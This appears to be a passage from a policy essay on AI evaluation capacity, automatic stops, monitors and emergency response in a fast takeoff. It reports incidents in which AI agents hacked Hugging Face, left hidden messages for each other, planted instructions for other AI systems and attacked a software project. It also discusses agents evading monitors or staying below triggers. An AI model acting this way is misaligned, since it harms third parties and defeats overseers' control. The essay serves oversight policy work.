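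OpenAI's new procedures could cut its response time to about an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts adds at most another half-hour before a pause. This would easily meet a one-day deadline if the monitor works and the pause reaches every copy. But AI agents can do a lot in an hour. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, which is roughly 150 an hour even when spread over all five days.

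A committee that needs a day to convene is too slow to help. Governments and companies could respond faster by letting a machine stop the system, by giving one person the authority to act alone, or by having AI do part of the advisers' work.

### Automatic stops

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, a "circuit breaker" halts trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% level applies.

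Regulators took 24 years to arrive at these numbers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recounts the history in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). After the crash of October 1987, it approved a trading halt whenever the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, then about 12% of its value. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. By October 1997 the threshold was 350 points, and a fall of only 4.5% triggered the first halt. Trading resumed half an hour later, and prices fell again, triggering a second halt. The SEC then approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, but in May 2010 the market fell 9% within a day and rebounded without any halt. The present thresholds date from 2012.

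A fixed trigger for AI would go out of date in the same way, and much sooner. A test score that only a dangerous model could reach in January might be ordinary by June, so whoever sets the trigger also needs a procedure for revising it.

The stock market's circuit breakers tripped four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread, each time because the index had fallen 7%. On March 9 the index crossed that level four minutes after trading opened. On March 16 it took one second, and no official could have decided to halt trading in that time. Still, people had prepared for these halts. As each one approached, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators and kept it open until every share was trading again. The exchanges also cancelled around 5,000 options trades that were executed after the halts began, but nobody can cancel what an AI agent does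 in the seconds before a stop takes effect.

It is less clear whether the halts did much good. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found them effective. The SEC agreed that the mechanism had worked as designed and saw no sign of harm, but found the evidence that it calmed the market inconclusive. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The industry claims more than its evidence supports, though a halt can still be worthwhile even if it only gives people time to think.

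A badly designed stop can make things worse. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both levels on Monday and again on Thursday of the first week, and the regulator suspended the system, saying it had done more harm than good (Lee and Shen (2016), in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*). Because the levels were only two percentage points apart, investors had good reason to sell after the first halt, before the second could begin.

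*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "magnet effect", in which approaching a circuit breaker makes it more likely to trip. In the paper's model, this happens because prices become much more volatile near the breaker, and the data support this. An AI company that saw a stop coming might likewise rush to finish a training run, and an AI model that knew the trigger level might stay just below it. Evaluators could make both responses harder by keeping some details of the trigger secret from the company and the model.

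Unlike a trading halt, an AI stop should also last until somebody shows that the cause is gone. Trading can resume after 15 minutes because another fall would trip the next breaker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, after repairing the service its agents had brought down, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

### Choosing the level and checking the monitor

A market circuit breaker is triggered by one number that everyone accepts, but a similar stop for an AI agent would have to rely on a monitor's judgement of how suspicious the agent's behaviour looks. Evaluators contribute mostly before any emergency, by finding out how good that judgement is.

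Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and a monitor gives each run a suspicion score. The company could attach a different response to each of three levels, much as the stock exchanges do. The figures here are invented:

| Level | Response | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms | Dangerous runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pause that run for 30 minutes | 1 in 100 | 100 a day | 95% |
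| Middle | Pause every run of that task | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | 80% |
| High | Suspend the model until someone approves a restart | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days | 50% |

At the low alarm threshold, false alarms waste 50 hours of agent time a day, which a company running 10,000 agents would hardly notice. But if those alarms suspended the whole model, a hundred suspensions a day would make it useless, and staff would soon disable the stop. The broadest response therefore needs the highest threshold, even though the monitor then misses more of the dangerous runs.

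Evaluators can measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on ordinary work that people have checked. To show with 95% confidence that the rate at the high level is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, or 30 days of this company's activity. If the company replaces its model every month, the measurement would finish just as the model is due to be replaced. Running the monitor on stored transcripts would take much less time, but those come from older models, which may behave differently.

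Evaluators can plant staged misbehaviour among real work to estimate how many dangerous runs the monitor misses. Even if the monitor catches all 60 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, and a real saboteur may not behave like a staged one. Evaluators should also try to fool or disable the monitor, as a hostile agent would. OpenAI plans something similar, with decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them and automatic probes that check whether the company's defences still work.

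Finally, they need to check that the stop works. The organisations that distribute American share prices test the market-wide circuit breakers four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall, and the exchanges resolved the differences before anyone needed the plans. A similar drill at OpenAI, using a harmless order to stop every copy of the model, could have found the version that responders missed until July 29.

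An automatic stop can only respond to signs that someone anticipated. A sensibly designed monitor in spring 2026 might not have checked for agents leaving each other messages in folder names.

### Human doubt and nuclear false alarms

A person on duty can respond to something unforeseen, and quickly if they don't have to ask permission. Nuclear forces have long had to decide how many decisions to leave to such people.

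On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, of how President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard the news. A military assistant woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he decided to wait for a second call. Gates writes that Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

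Accounts vary, and one document from the National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. A more reassuring official report, probably on the same alarm and also published by the Archive, says officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The report credits duplicate systems and direct lines from the sensors, which let officers bypass the faulty display.

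In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not order a launch, but his report would have influenced those who could. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and partly because he did not fully trust the system. Ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

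In both cases, people avoided a terrible mistake because they had some reason to doubt the alarm and a few minutes to check it. To do the same, a duty officer for AI would need a source of evidence that fails for different reasons than the monitor and a good idea of how the monitor goes wrong, both of which evaluators can provide.

An AI duty officer who is in doubt should pause the system rather than wait. A nuclear launch is irreversible, so doubt was a reason to hold back. A company can usually reverse a short pause, but it may not be able to reverse what the system does if it keeps running. At OpenAI on June 27, the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI's staff stopped everything within an hour, while they still knew very little about what had happened.

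Governments could therefore delegate reversible steps and keep the irreversible ones for elected leaders. A duty officer might have the power to suspend one model for 72 hours, or to cut its internet access, without asking anyone. The suspension would end automatically unless a minister renewed it, and an independent panel would review every use. Deleting a model or cutting power to a region would still need approval from elected leaders.

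The distinction no longer holds when people depend on the system. Suspending a model that hospitals use to manage patients' drugs could kill someone, and no later decision would reverse that. Evaluators and hospital staff could work out beforehand which uses must continue, perhaps on an older model, so that the duty officer doesn't have to.

Frequent false alarms also make people complacent. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained after the 1979 incident that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' complacency about them worried him. After more false alarms in 1980, the defence secretary told Carter to be prepared for another but thought "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). He was right, although Petrov's case suggests the outcome may have depended on who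 was on duty.

### AI advisers

AI might help people think faster instead of replacing their judgement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for preparing such help in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and "filled with far more risks".

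Technology would speed up while people still deliberated at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help by checking claims, making forecasts and predicting the effects of a policy. Governments need to start using them early because officials take time to learn to use and trust a tool. When MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper appeared, British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments should start changing the procurement rules before a crisis.

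They also set limits on how much people can leave to AI. Some dangers will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, and new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate however clever the advisers are. Leaders may reject correct advice because they dislike it. Even with superintelligent advisers, the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly decisions could be made.

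The cost of waiting for people is easy to calculate:

response time = time people need + (time AI can help with ÷ speed-up)

In the earlier example, a well-prepared country took seven days to halt a system. Suppose AI can speed up the four days spent confirming the danger and finding the system, but not the three spent deciding on and carrying out the halt. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.4 days. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the total below three days. An AI adviser could therefore be enough for a country with five days left, but a country with only one day would also need to take people out of some of the decisions.

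MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that an AI adviser could be sycophantic, telling leaders what they already believe. In an AI emergency, the adviser could have the same fault as the system causing the trouble, which would be worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathetic reading of the agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry may have been a mild example of this.

There seems to be no published test of how well AI systems advise a government during an AI emergency, and the evidence from similar work is not encouraging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiments with open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Advice in a crisis is also very open-ended,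 and the minister may never find out whether it was right.

Evaluators could begin with records from real incidents, changed enough that the AI adviser can't just remember what happened. They might give it what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 and ask whether to stop the test. To measure sycophancy, they could tell one copy of the adviser that the minister wants to keep the model running and another that the minister wants it off. If the advice differs in 20 cases out of 100, the minister should give little weight to the adviser's agreement. Evaluators could also compare its advice about its own developer's models with its advice about a competitor's.

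None of this would catch a model that behaves well in tests and badly in a real emergency. A government would be safer asking two models from different companies and having a human evaluator look into any disagreement. That takes longer, but the models can answer in minutes, and the evaluator only has to check where they differ.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. A government could then put duty officers on call around the clock and lower the thresholds for automatic stops. Someone independent would have to decide how to measure the automated share. Anthropic's estimate that its model led 26% of research work in August does not show that AI is halfway to that point, because leading work is not the same as automating labour.

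### The four benefits at different speeds

How much evaluation capacity is worth in an emergency depends on the time between the first sign of danger and the point of no return. These ratings are judgements based on the response times above and in the earlier examples:

| Benefit | Months left | Weeks left | Days left | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a halt | Strong | Strong if the team is ready | Enough for a short pause | Only through an automatic stop |
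| Legitimacy | Strong | Moderate | Only what already exists | Almost none until afterwards |
| Investigation | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| Crisis advice | Useful, but easier to replace | Strong | Strong if someone is on call | A phone call at most |

With months left, evaluators can test a suspicious model twice by different methods, and even the unprepared country in the earlier example, which needed 24 days, would halt in time. With two weeks left, that country would be too late, but one with a standing team could still succeed. With only days left, officials would have to suspend the model on the first credible result and let evaluators confirm it with the model off. The last few hours are too short for a useful confirmation test, so evaluators can help only by having already chosen the threshold for an automatic stop and checked the monitor.

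Legitimacy weakens before testing does, because persuading people takes longer than testing a model. Foreign evaluators can repeat a test within months, or perhaps weeks if they have worked with the team before. With only a few days, officials have to rely on the reputation their evaluators already have and the powers legislators have already granted. In the last hours, nobody has time to consent to a halt. People may still accept it afterwards if they had agreed to the rule behind it and a review finds that officials followed that rule.

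Investigation loses the most value as events speed up. The Hugging Face inquiry took about four weeks from the first visit to the published report, so with months left, companies could apply the lessons of a similar inquiry before the danger became irreversible. With weeks left, they would have to act on early findings, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls before the reports came out. In a few days, investigators can trace which system is responsible but can rarely learn why it misbehaved. In a few hours, responders will be too busy stopping the system to investigate it. But the table undervalues investigation in one respect, because OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which grew out of the July incident, could save people in a much faster one.

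Advice follows a different pattern. A government with months left has time to find experts it had never heard of, so a list drawn up in advance makes less difference. The list matters much more with weeks left, when there is little time to check people for conflicts of interest or get them security clearance. With days left, an adviser the government can reach at once may be the most valuable part of the evaluation capacity, because officials must make most decisions before anyone else understands the problem. Even in the last few hours, a single phone call, which was all Brzezinski needed, might let an evaluator tell the duty officer that this kind of alarm is usually false, or that it never is.

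### How likely the shortest deadlines are

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a very fast takeoff "decently likely". *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that gradual progress can cross a threshold beyond which everything changes. It gives the example of nuclear fission in a reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and runs away if each produces slightly more. Over a thousand generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 23,000-fold at an average of 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold at 1.01.

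A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that intelligence has at least one threshold past which ability jumps. Nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, so if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, evaluators can't set an automatic stop safely below one. They could still base a stop on behaviour, such as agents reaching the internet without permission.

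They also think superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and that speed matters only because a faster takeoff leaves people less time to prevent its development. On this view, even the left-hand column of the table is too optimistic, since a halt only postpones disaster if somebody later restarts the work. Evaluators would be most useful for persuading governments to stop well before takeoff. The argument assumes that people would not learn to control such a system if they had a few more years. If there is a reasonable chance that they would, a slower takeoff is safer, and a halt that gives them more time is worth having.

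Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will. A hospital or a bank, for example, takes time to reorganise around a better model. If they are right, many of the dangers will develop over months or years, and evaluators will usually have time to confirm a result and explain it. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and want to measure it partly to get early warning.

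Slow institutions hinder an agent much less once it is already running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them, and together they took roughly 150 actions an hour. So Kapoor and colleagues may well be right about the economy as a whole, even if some emergencies inside AI companies leave only days or hours to respond.

They also call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. AISI's incident gives this some support. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, a human maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI had not yet noticed the attack, so it had warned neither of them. But AISI also reports that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, which it doubts would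 reliably stop a more capable agent.

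## Is evaluation capacity worth its cost if warning fails?

Evaluation capacity can be useful in a fast takeoff and still be a poor use of money and evaluators' time, because both could go to something that helps more when events move quickly. Economists have a standard way to assess spending on information that may arrive too late.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Two 1974 papers examined when a government should build on land that it can never restore. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain effects as certain. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. Both papers showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't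 mind risk.

A planner who waits may learn something and then choose better. The benefit of being able to do so is called option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. If A and B are the later benefits of building and of preserving, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

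The first term is what planners get if they learn the facts and then pick the better option, and the second is what they get if they choose now, based on average outcomes. The difference is never negative, because planners who learn the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and publishing is worth 10 units, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and publishing does 60 units of harm. Publishing is therefore worth 3 units on average, so a company that had to decide today would publish. With a perfect test, it would publish only harmless models, which is worth 9 units on average, so the option to wait for the test is worth 6. With the imperfect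 test from the earlier example, which catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the option is worth about 5.3. The company should wait for the imperfect test if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than about 5.3 units.

But this assumes that the company can still change its mind. Fisher points out that the option to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting are each worthless without the other. If the company will publish next week regardless and the test takes a month, the option is worth nothing, however good the test is. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the result arrives in time, the option is worth about half a unit.

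People can also use option value to argue for doing nothing. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, discusses the claim that governments should postpone climate controls until the science improves. Waiting avoids unrecoverable costs, but the warming that occurs in the meantime may also be irreversible. An AI company can similarly argue that officials should wait for more evidence before halting development. If development continues while they wait, they may lose the chance to stop it. A short halt usually keeps more choices open, because the company can restart.

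A halt is useful only if somebody learns something during it. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information about the future arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". But somebody has to test an AI model to learn about it, and without a team ready to do so, officials may learn very little from a month's pause.

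Option value may also be smaller than its appeal suggests. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, whether AI evaluation capacity is worth its cost may depend mostly on ordinary questions, such as how useful the tests are at each takeoff speed and what else the money could buy.

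### A worked example

The figures below are invented. In a slow takeoff, evaluation capacity is worth 20 units, 10 from warning and 10 from the other four benefits combined. If warning fails, the capacity's value falls steeply as takeoff gets faster.

| Takeoff | Chance | Value of capacity | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow enough for warning | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Lasting months | 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
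| Lasting days | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | | | 12 |

Only 2 of the 12 units come from takeoffs too fast for warning. Someone certain that takeoff would be that fast, but who still thought months more likely than days by the same ratio, would value capacity at 4 units.

Now suppose the same money could buy something worth 8 units at every speed. Capacity wins by 12 to 8. But if p is the chance of a slow takeoff, the two are equal when

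20p + 4(1 − p) = 8

which gives p = 25%. Below that, the alternative is better.

The result depends mainly on the chance of a slow takeoff, the value of evaluation capacity in one (20 units), and the value of the alternative (8 units). The value of capacity in a takeoff lasting days has little effect, since tripling it adds only 0.4 units. Doubling the value in a takeoff lasting months adds 1.8 units, about as much as raising the chance of a slow takeoff by 11 percentage points.

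Capacity still beats the alternative only because of the warning it could provide in a slow takeoff. Without that benefit, capacity would be worth 7 units, slightly less than the alternative's 8. So anyone who defends capacity on the other four benefits alone has to show that the alternative is worth less than assumed here, or that those benefits are worth more. If the alternative were worth only 3, capacity would be the better choice even with no chance of a slow takeoff.

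Governments could also split the budget. A small team with good access and records might provide most of the benefit of evaluation capacity. Suppose half the money buys three-quarters of capacity's value, while half the money spent on the alternative buys half of its value. Splitting the budget then yields 9 + 4 = 13 units, more than either choice alone. It is the best of the three options as long as the chance of a slow takeoff is between about 8% and 75%, so people who disagree a lot about takeoff speed could still agree to fund a core team. This argument fails if the first half of the money spent on capacity buys no more than the second, because splitting would then never beat the better of the two choices.

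### What governments spend

Britain spends far more than the United States. DSIT's research plans (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year through 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives this sum as $161 million and reports that it came amid growing concern about the summer's incidents. If AISI spent the new money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. Its staff includes more than a hundred technical experts.

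CAISI, its American counterpart, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. It has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

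Congress may increase the budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, admitting that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

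These sums are smaller than the cost of a mistaken halt. In the earlier made-up example, pausing one model for a week cost $100 million. CAISI's evaluators would save as much as the center costs if they prevented one such needless pause every ten years. AISI, at its planned £60 million a year, would have to prevent one about every 15 months. Most of the savings would go to companies and their customers, though, while taxpayers pay for the evaluators.

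The American turnover also matters for option value, because losing experienced staff is harder to reverse than keeping a team small. A government can increase a small team's budget within a year, but it can't quickly replace people who knew the models and whom to call.

### What else the money could buy

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, has a large advantage in a fast takeoff because nobody has to react. A model that has been made to accept being switched off will still do so when there is only an hour left. But researchers need to find a method that works before takeoff, or get AI to find one during it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes the hope that each generation of AI could help align the next. This is much more likely to work if progress is continuous, since a sudden jump could produce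 a model that its predecessor can't understand or check.

Somebody also has to test whether the method worked. AISI told the prime minister in November that evidence of this is lacking for more capable systems. Without it, a company in a fast takeoff will have to guess whether the method worked.

Shutdown hardware means chips or data centre equipment that can stop a model on command. It could act within seconds, faster than any official, but it has to be installed wherever the model runs, and it needs a reliable trigger. Someone who thinks takeoff will last days should probably spend more on this hardware than on a large team of testers, but would still need a few testers to set and check the trigger.

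Social resilience includes repairing software flaws, watching for new diseases and keeping hospitals running when their networks fail. These measures can help at any takeoff speed if they are in place beforehand, and they are useful even if takeoff never comes. According to The Straits Times, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. One had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

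The HM Treasury package included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Together these sums are almost two and a half times the new money for AISI. Such spending on resilience is probably the closest real equivalent to the alternative worth 8 units at every speed, but its value would fall if takeoff produced an AI that could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them.

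An international agreement to stop or slow AI development could change the speed of takeoff. In the worked example, an agreement that moved 20 percentage points of probability from the fast cases to the slow one would raise the value of evaluation capacity from 12 units to 15.2, because governments would more often have time to act on a warning. The agreement's direct benefits would probably be much larger than that increase. If such an agreement were achievable, pursuing it would be a better use of a government's effort than any testing programme.

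An agreement to stop would be difficult to reach in time. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on an AI compact while Britain leads it in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. In Davidson's fast case, a takeoff that began on the day Burnham spoke would be over by the end of March. Burnham's principles, which include human control and independent verification of AI development, also fall some way short of an agreement to stop. Verification would require evaluators whom several governments trust, so evaluators would still be needed under an agreement.

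Each of these alternatives works better with some testing, so there is a good case for keeping a core team. The case for a large budget is weak, because a trigger or a treaty may need only a few dozen skilled testers.

### How evaluations can do harm

A reassuring result can make things worse if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Mythos 5 had a fairly good alignment assessment at release but attacked real people and organisations in AISI's test that summer. In the worked example, evaluation capacity is worth less than the alternative if false reassurance does more than 4 units of harm on average. The damage is likely to be worst in a fast takeoff, because there may be no time to discover the mistake.

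Evaluators can reply that they state the limits of their tests, and that without their work officials would have only the company's own reassurances. The second point is stronger, because a minister may well forget a list of limitations but will probably remember that an independent body found nothing wrong. Evaluators could reduce this danger by stating in the same sentence as the result which kinds of misbehaviour the test would have missed.

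Another drawback is that companies control AISI's access to their models. Developers let AISI test models with the safety filters switched off because they trust it, and they could stop. Money can create dependence too. OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models, which is more than AISI's original budget for three years. The credits go to a different body, but ministers might be slower to publish an embarrassing finding about a company helping to pay for another of their projects.

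OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may simply want a competent tester, but it may also prefer a tester that needs its permission to evaluate its models. Evaluators generally say that limited access is better than none, which is true as long as they are free to report when their access was too limited to support a conclusion. A legal right to test models would be better, and some of the pending bills would provide one.

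Spending more money can't quickly increase the number of experts. The House bill caps how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap because the right number wasn't clear. Even without a cap, many of the people the center would want could instead work on alignment or on securing companies' systems. Evaluation overlaps with that work, so the loss from hiring them is smaller than it looks. For example, AISI was doing alignment research when it replayed its July incident to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. But a tester who spends most of the year running the same checks on every new model contributes much less to alignment, and AI could probably take over much of that routine work.

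The most uncomfortable objection is that the incidents of 2026 arose during testing itself. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

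Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Besides attacking a software project, it tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and carry them out, and one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same task. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A government safety test of a more capable model might have caused serious damage.

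AISI replies that its job is to uncover such behaviour, and that finding it in a controlled evaluation lets people address it before more capable models are widely deployed. It tested the models in configurations that were not available to the public. It has promised to limit internet access more tightly, with staff having to justify it each time, and to check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

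This is a reasonable defence of testing, though a test in which agents contacted strangers was not fully "controlled". Closing AISI would not have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, since companies would still test their own models. But tests become riskier as models become more capable, and tighter controls make tests less realistic. Evaluators may eventually have to refuse to run a test because they can't contain the model. In a fast takeoff this could happen within weeks, and the refusal might then be the most informative result they could give.

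### Should evaluators plan for short timelines?

The worked example uses fixed probabilities for each takeoff speed. A related debate is about timelines, meaning how long it will be before AI reaches human level or can automate AI research, regardless of how fast takeoff is after that.

People who want to prioritise short timelines argue that each person's work makes more difference if AI arrives soon, because fewer others will have had time to help. They also argue that today's specialists know the leading companies and may have less influence later, if governments take over AI projects or new companies overtake the current ones. If AI arrives in 2045, they say, there will be time to deal with it later.

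On the other hand, people can accomplish more if timelines are longer. An organisation can train staff who train others, researchers can build on earlier results, and legislators can pass laws that take years to come into force. If everyone works only on what could be useful within two years, nobody will start this slower work.

The two sides can compare their priorities by multiplying:

value of preparing for a scenario = chance of the scenario × difference the preparation makes if it happens

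If there is a 20% chance of short timelines and an 80% chance of longer ones, preparing for short timelines is the better choice only if it would make more than four times as much difference when they happen. That is plausible for a tester who could join an emergency team this month, but much less so for a funder with $100 million, because there may not be enough trained people to hire within a few months. Experienced staff might reasonably concentrate on short timelines while large funders plan for longer ones.

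People also disagree about how timelines affect takeoff speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents a case that an early takeoff would be slower, because only a few companies are at the frontier, which makes it easier for them to agree to slow down, and because there is less unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump. On this view, time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly. One commenter guessed that it was ten times as valuable for alignment research. An evaluation that revealed a dangerous ability could persuade the leading companies to agree to slow down.

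The reverse is also plausible. With more years to prepare, institutions might slow a later takeoff, and progress that depends on building chip factories would be slower than progress in software. Another commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The post doesn't fully endorse the case it presents, and its authors accepted this objection. The post also dates from when the leading companies were all Western and AI systems were much weaker, so its claim that coordination is easiest now needs rechecking.

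This disagreement affects which parts of evaluation capacity to fund first. Complete records, agreed triggers and a list of people on call can be ready within months and would still be useful in ten years. Training courses and new institutes take longer, and would contribute little if takeoff began next spring. A government that is unsure about timelines can fund the quick measures now and use whatever money is left to start on the slow ones.
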